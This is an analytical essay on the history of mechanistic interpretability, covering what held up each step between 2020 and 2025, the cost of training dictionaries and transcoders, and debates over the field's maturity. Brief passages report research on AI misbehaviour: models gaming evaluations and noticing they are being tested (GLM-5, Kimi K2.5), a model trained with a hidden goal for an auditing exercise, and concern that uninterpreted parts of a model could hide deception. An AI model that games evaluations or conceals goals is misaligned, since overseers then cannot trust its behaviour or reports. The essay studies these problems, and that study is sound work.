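In his 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah argued for working on the largest models available. He expected companies to build them regardless of what safety researchers did, and he thought large models differed in kind from small ones. The largest language models of the time sometimes gave false answers to questions whose answers they could be shown to know. Nobody could study this in smaller models, which struggled to say anything coherent. Some abilities, such as arithmetic, can also appear suddenly as models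 grow.

Olah, explaining why he had just helped to found a company that trains the largest models, estimated that researchers who wait for other people's models would be one to three years behind. He thought a separate team inside a company that trains large models might lag by six months to a year, because it would need special infrastructure and help from people who know the model. Academic laboratories would be much further behind. He argued that if research on the largest models is far more effective, that advantage could outweigh most other considerations, and he used twenty times as an illustration.

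Work since then suggests that small models are a good place to find methods. Researchers first worked out induction heads, superposition, sparse autoencoders and transcoder circuits in models of at most 1.4 billion parameters. They used large models mostly to check whether the methods still worked and what they missed. But people with daily access to large models did much of the small-model work. The record therefore shows that small models are enough to test an idea, but it is weaker evidence that people who had only seen small models would have had the same ideas.

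For studying behaviour, Olah's argument has held up better. *vLLM-Lens* cites a 2026 study in which Read and co-authors found signs of gaming evaluations in GLM-5, which has about 750 billion parameters, and awareness of being evaluated in Kimi K2.5. They did not find the same phenomenon in smaller models. Both models have public weights, so the study supports working on large models but does not show that researchers have to join the companies that train them. Goodfire's run came less than four months after Kimi K2 Thinking appeared, a much shorter lag than Olah had expected for outsiders. His estimate may still be right for models whose weights stay private.

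Olah suggested that a few organisations could train models once for many people to study, and he pointed to CERN as an example of how a field can share equipment that no single laboratory can afford. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) put a version of this into practice with *NNsight and NDIF*. A researcher writes an experiment on an ordinary computer, and a shared service runs it on a large open model that is already loaded. The service is designed to handle models up to the size of Llama 3.1 405B by splitting them across many processors.

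Such services last only as long as someone runs them. Goodfire once offered the features of Llama 3.3 70B through an online interface, but *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* now carries a February 2026 notice that the company has deprecated the interface. By contrast, anyone who downloaded Gemma Scope can still use all of its dictionaries.

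## The steps compared: insight, compute, tools, access and labour

The main steps since 2020 waited mostly for an idea, software, or people with enough time. Lack of access to models held up only part of one step, the evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning in large models, and compute was never the last thing missing. In the table below, each wait runs from the date when everything else was available to the date of publication. The last column rates the evidence about what was missing.

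| Step | What it needed, and since when | What came last | Wait | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits in image models, March 2020 | Trained network (2014), clear pictures of what neurons detect (November 2017), people to study the weights (from 2018) | Tools until 2017, then labour | 28 months after the tools, about six years after the network | Medium |
| Attention-head circuits, December 2021 | Transformers (2017), GPT-2 (2019), algebra that others had already derived | Insight | Two to four years | Fairly high |
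| Toy models of superposition, September 2022 | Compressed sensing (long established), the superposition conjecture (March 2020) | Insight, closely followed by labour | 30 months | Medium |
| Autoencoders on small models, October 2023 | Sparse coding (1996), a dictionary for BERT (March 2021), a reason to expect many sparse features (September 2022) | Insight | 31 months after the BERT dictionary, 13 after the toy models | Fairly high |
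| Autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, May 2024 | A method that worked (October 2023), a pipeline for much more data (built in between) | Engineers' labour | 7½ months | Fairly high |
| Circuits of transcoder features, 2024 | Code and open models (2023), evidence that sparse dictionaries work (autumn 2023) | Insight, which needed the previous result | At most 15 months | Medium |
| Attribution graphs, March 2025 | Transcoder circuits (2024), features that span layers (October 2024), an interface (by March 2025) | Labour and tools | 5 months after October 2024 | Medium |
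| Public attribution graphs, May 2025 | Open weights and transcoders (August 2024), the method (March 2025) | Software | Nine weeks | High |
| Explaining attention patterns, July 2025 | Tables for pairs of tokens (2021), interpretable features (October 2023) | Labour, and perhaps still an idea | 21 months | Low |

The confidence ratings depend largely on what happened after each result. Outsiders repeated the small autoencoder experiments almost at once, so they must have had the equipment. The evidence for the image circuits is mostly one team's memory of its own work. The conclusion about Claude 3 Sonnet relies partly on Anthropic's recruiting post.

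Access mattered less than one might expect, partly because small models are a fair guide to larger ones. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) reports that models of different sizes tend to use the same algorithms for a task and the same types of components to carry them out. Larger models generally use larger circuits, so a small model may still give too simple a picture.

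### Costs rose while waits fell

Ameisen and colleagues assumed that an H100 processor does about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. The table below compares costs at that speed and a price of three dollars an hour. The first and last rows are estimates based on dictionary sizes, and the last also assumes that Claude 3.5 Haiku has the same dimensions as Gemma 2 9B.

| Training run | Operations | H100 time | Cost |
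|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096-feature dictionary for a one-layer model | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 7 minutes | 33 cents |
| Cross-layer transcoder, Gemma 2 2B | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 210 hours | $630 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, Gemma 2 9B | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 3,844 hours | $11,500 |
| Largest cross-layer transcoder, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2 × 10²³ | 120,000 hours | $360,000 |

The larger Gemma transcoder takes about 34,500 times as much arithmetic as the small dictionary, and the one for Haiku perhaps a million times as much. Yet the small dictionary came slowly and the transcoders quickly, which suggests that money was not the main obstacle. All four waits of more than two years came before work that needed little computing, while the two most expensive steps took 7½ and 5 months.

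More labour could also have saved some of this compute. Ameisen and colleagues calculate that routines that skip inactive features could cut the arithmetic by a factor of up to half the number of layers. For Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, that is a factor of up to 13, which could bring the $630 down to about $50. They did not write these routines, presumably because they had the processors and engineers were scarcer.

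### Were the later waits short because the field had grown?

The steps that waited long for ideas all came early and those that needed the most resources all came late, so a step's type is hard to separate from its date. Meanwhile, the field grew a great deal. Olah counted about ten researchers on circuits projects in 2020. In July 2025, Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours estimated that mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of people five years earlier to potentially hundreds. His guest, Neel Nanda, had mentored about 50 people in four years, according to 80,000 Hours, and said the field was "tiny" when he joined.

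Anthropic's interpretability team had 18 members in June 2024 and was looking for at least five more senior engineers and two managers. Author counts are a poor guide to the team's size. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published a few weeks earlier, has 26 authors, so the 27 listed on *Circuit Tracing* don't show that the team had grown by half.

More people seem to shorten the wait for an idea, but by much less than in proportion to their number. In strict proportion, a field that grew from ten people to 200 would wait six weeks for an idea instead of 30 months. Two steps after 2023 needed an idea more than they needed processors. Two groups built circuits from transcoders within 15 months of the evidence that made this worthwhile, so a larger field probably did help. But explaining attention patterns took 21 months, when the field was larger than ever, and the problem is still only partly solved.

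How the waits are measured also exaggerates the difference. The wait for an engineering step starts when a method has just worked and a team is ready to scale it up, whereas the wait for an idea starts when, judging years later, someone could have had it, even if nobody was looking. The 7½ months before the Claude 3 Sonnet results could include up to 135 person-months of work, if all 18 people worked on nothing else. The 30 months before the toy models probably included far less work on the problem, since the few people most likely to do it were busy with other things.

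The conceptual steps that needed few resources came late, but this is weak evidence that ideas are slow to develop. Some of those steps may only have needed a few people to take an unfashionable question seriously.

### Failed attempts and the order of the steps

After its work on toy models, Anthropic's team explored all three remedies for superposition, and spent significant time on models that avoided it before giving up on that approach. Bricken and colleagues also spent "quite some time" looking for a simple numerical measure of whether an autoencoder was working, but did not find a satisfactory one.

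Separate groups could have done most of this at the same time. Trying one-hot activations and training an autoencoder do not depend on each other's results. If three approaches each take four months to test and only one works, a team that tries them one at a time in random order will succeed after eight months on average, while three teams working in parallel will succeed after four. With n approaches of t months each, the single team takes t(n + 1)/2 months on average, so parallel work saves more time when there are more plausible approaches.

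Something like this did happen when Conjecture was testing sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was considering several options. Lee Sharkey estimated that his group's report saved between 0.1 and 4 months, which suggests that the gain was modest. Parallel teams also can't test an approach nobody has proposed, and until 2022 hardly anyone proposed ways to take features out of superposition.

Only some of the steps strictly needed the one before:

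- The algebra for attention heads did not use any result from image models. What carried over was the conviction that weights are worth reading.
- The toy models needed the superposition conjecture from 2020. The attention-head work made the problem more urgent but did not supply any part of the experiment.
- Sparse autoencoders could have come before the toy models, which mainly gave researchers a reason to look for more features than neurons.
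- The work on Claude 3 Sonnet needed the result on a one-layer model to justify the expense. The team also tried the method on an intermediate model with eight layers, described in the Transformer Circuits Thread.
- Attribution graphs needed the 2021 idea of holding attention fixed, but they did not strictly need sparse features, since ordinary neurons might have served too.

The longest chain of results that each prompted the next runs from the 2020 conjecture through the toy models, the small autoencoders and the transcoder circuits to the 2025 attribution graphs. Most of these results gave researchers a reason to try the next step but were not technically required for it, so a group with enough confidence could have skipped some of them. Soares's distinction between serial and parallel work therefore fits this history only loosely, because the order depended partly on what people believed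 was worth trying.

### What could researchers explain at each date?

Mechanistic interpretability seems to have matured less steadily when judged by how much of a model researchers can explain, and how strictly they have tested the explanation, than when judged by the size of the systems they study.

| Date | Model | What researchers could explain | Strongest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | InceptionV1, about 10,000 neurons | About 3,000 neurons "quite well" | Curve detectors written by hand behaved like the learned ones |
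| 2021 | Two-layer transformers without MLP layers | How the model continues repeated text | The heads attended as predicted on random tokens |
| 2022 | GPT-2 small, 12 layers | One type of sentence, where 26 heads reproduced 87% of the score difference | Removing many combinations of heads, which the circuit failed in the worst case |
| 2023 | One-layer transformer | 79% of the MLP layer's benefit, with 4,096 features | Blind ratings, and effects on the output that training had not used |
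| 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet, one layer | At least 65% of the variance in the activations | Changing single features changed the answers |
| 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts | Changing groups of features had broadly the predicted effects |

The percentages measure different things, so they don't form a trend, but the tests tended to become looser as the models grew. For example, nobody has rebuilt part of Claude by hand the way Cammarata and colleagues rebuilt curve detectors.

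The most thoroughly tested explanation of a whole model may be for one that only does modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division). Nanda read an algorithm built on trigonometric functions from the model's weights. The algorithm predicted that the neurons would occupy only six dimensions of a 12,000-dimensional space, which the talk *Mechanistic Interpretability* calls "a pretty fantastic approximation". Removing the parts used by the algorithm made the model perform much worse, while removing everything else slightly improved its performance. These results are strong evidence for the explanation, but the model does only one narrow task.

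Researchers can mislabel features even when they can check every case. Ameisen and colleagues could test the addition features in Claude 3.5 Haiku on every pair of two-digit numbers, and found that they had made numerous mistakes when they judged features only from examples of text. For instance, they had labelled one feature as responding to sums that end in 5, when it was actually for adding a 6 to a 9. They expect such mistakes to be worse for vaguer concepts, such as different degrees of refusal, where nobody can list all the cases.

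### Three meanings of "mature"

On a strict definition, a field is mature when its researchers can explain how a model works in general. Ameisen and colleagues describe their ideal as a map whose parts and connections keep the same meaning on every input, and admit that a graph for one prompt falls short of it. Hu and colleagues also want researchers to show how the roles of a mechanism's parts fit together and which aspects stay the same in other models and training runs. The evidence for such consistency is mixed. The algorithms in circuits have been fairly consistent across models, but individual features can differ between separately trained autoencoders, even when the features together span much the same space.

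A second definition of maturity requires results strong enough to guarantee safety. Olah called the hope of ruling out harmful behaviour by checking a model's features "ambitious and wild and kind of crazy" and said the field was nowhere near it. The missing features in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionaries show that the field was still far from this goal in 2024.

The third is usefulness, where the field has more results. One of Nanda's favourite examples is an experiment by Sam Marks and others, who trained a language model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams, some of them with a sparse autoencoder, to find it. Most teams found the goal, and the fastest one had an autoencoder. That team's member in New York finished before colleagues on the west coast had started work. The comparison involved only a few teams and one model, so the speed may owe as much to that person as to the tool.

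Nanda also describes a study in which researchers extracted a concept from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, and taught it to grandmasters, who had been unable to solve problems that required it. He knows of no other case of people learning a superhuman concept from a model in this way. Both examples suggest that researchers can learn something valuable from a model they only partly understand.

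### Is full understanding still a realistic aim?

In February 2023, Nanda told AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that the core goal was to take a trained network and understand what it does and why. By July 2025 he had concluded that the ambitious version of this "hasn't really panned out". He told 80,000 Hours that models are too messy for anyone to understand them well enough to rule out deception, since the unexplained part could always contain it. He once saw a low chance that interpretability would be an incredibly big deal, and now sees a high chance that it will be a "medium big deal".

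That December his team at Google DeepMind changed direction. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), he argued for choosing problems with a clear connection to safety and measuring progress on tasks that researchers can score on today's models. He cited Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet can tell that it is being evaluated, in which simple steering had worked better than complex methods. His team had similarly found earlier that plain classifiers beat autoencoders at detecting harmful requests.

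In his more hopeful case, Olah observes that people tend to regard interpretability as either trivial or impossible, although a problem can simply be very hard. He notes that biology isn't easy, but nobody concludes that cells are impossible to understand. Interpretability researchers also have great advantages over neuroscientists. They know the strength of every connection in a network, can record every neuron without damaging anything, and can repeat an experiment as often as they like. Colleagues can study exactly the same network and discuss the same neurons.

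Olah also expects large networks to have a hidden organisation that would make them easier to study in parts. Some layers of InceptionV1 are split into branches, with one specialising in colour, another in curves and a third in three-dimensional shapes. He found the same grouping in the early layers of image models without branches by analysing the strength of connections between neurons. He had not seen it in language models, but thought superposition might be hiding it.

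Sparse features made it possible to begin testing that prediction. So far the results offer only limited support, since Ameisen's team could read the overall map of connections only in narrow areas such as addition. Better dictionaries might reveal more order, if there is more to find.

The two researchers disagree less than this suggests. In a review on Neuronpedia, Nanda, Jack Lindsey and Tom McGrath also compare the study of AI models to biology, which was useful long before it could explain an organism completely. Nanda's case against guarantees is stronger at present because it rests on gaps that several teams have measured. Olah's case is better as a reason to continue basic research, since five years is a short time for a problem of this kind.

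### Five years of interpretability and nine doublings

*Zoom In* appeared on 10 March 2020 and *Circuit Tracing* on 27 March 2025, 1,843 days later. Kwa and colleagues at METR (2025) measured AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete with 50% success, based on how long a skilled person needs. They found that this length doubled about every 207 days. At that rate, it would double about nine times between the two papers, a nearly 500-fold increase. At a doubling time of four months, which is closer to recent estimates, it would double about 15 times, an increase of more than 30,000-fold.

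These numbers come from comparing a duration with a rate, so they are less alarming than they sound. Capabilities would have doubled nine times between the two papers even if the second had been twice as good or had failed. The count also depends on the starting point, since starting from *Feature Visualization* in November 2017 gives 13 doublings, though what researchers knew in 2025 is the same.

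Feature count is a misleading measure of progress in interpretability to compare with the growth in task length. Anthropic's largest dictionary grew from 131,072 features in October 2023 to about 34 million in May 2024. That is eight doublings in 230 days, or about one every four weeks, far faster than the growth in task length. The attribution graphs of 2025 explained things that this dictionary could not, although Anthropic's largest cross-layer transcoder, ten months later, had only 30 million features.

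A better comparison would require knowing how much understanding is needed to make a model of a given capability safe, and when that understanding and that capability will each arrive, but nobody knows either. Several generations of models can be released during a two-year wait for one step, so a method that works only on the models it was designed for may be out of date before it is ready.

### What AI assistance relieves

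Olah mentioned automation by AI as one way interpretability might keep up with larger models. Language models have described features since 2023, which saves people a lot of reading, though automated ratings can mislead. Attribution graphs still take much more human time. When Anthropic published them, it wrote that its method takes a few hours even for a short prompt.

*Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to automate the interpretation of attribution graphs. Its evidence comes from Gemma 2 2B on short factual prompts. The post proposes running the system on the capitals of all US states, then of all countries, and checking the results by changing features in the model. The method doesn't yet explain attention, and the post doesn't claim that it will work unchanged on larger models or long chains of reasoning. It is a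 promising prototype, but it doesn't show that such tools have already sped up discoveries.

In his July 2025 interviews, Nanda said language models had become very good at writing code, searching the literature and helping newcomers learn the field. He thought they performed at about the level of a junior colleague and were poor at matching an expert. Models have improved a great deal since, so his assessment probably understates what they can do in late 2026. But it is one researcher's experience, and nobody seems to have measured how much AI assistance speeds up interpretability projects.

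The help described so far mostly relieves labour, including the engineering that limited the work on Claude 3 Sonnet. An invented example shows how much that could matter. If engineering accounted for 80% of a 7½-month project and AI made that part five times faster, the project would take

7.5 × (0.2 + 0.8/5) = 2.7 months

The same assistance in March 2020 would have done little to shorten the 30-month wait for the toy models unless it had also prompted someone to try them. AI could help with that by proposing good ideas or by making it easier to test many unpromising ones. It would not give outsiders access to private weights, and it could increase demand for compute, because people who design experiments faster will want to run more. Researchers would also spend more of their time checking. Ameisen's team mislabelled features whose behaviour it could test completely, and an automated system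 could make the same kind of mistake across millions of features.
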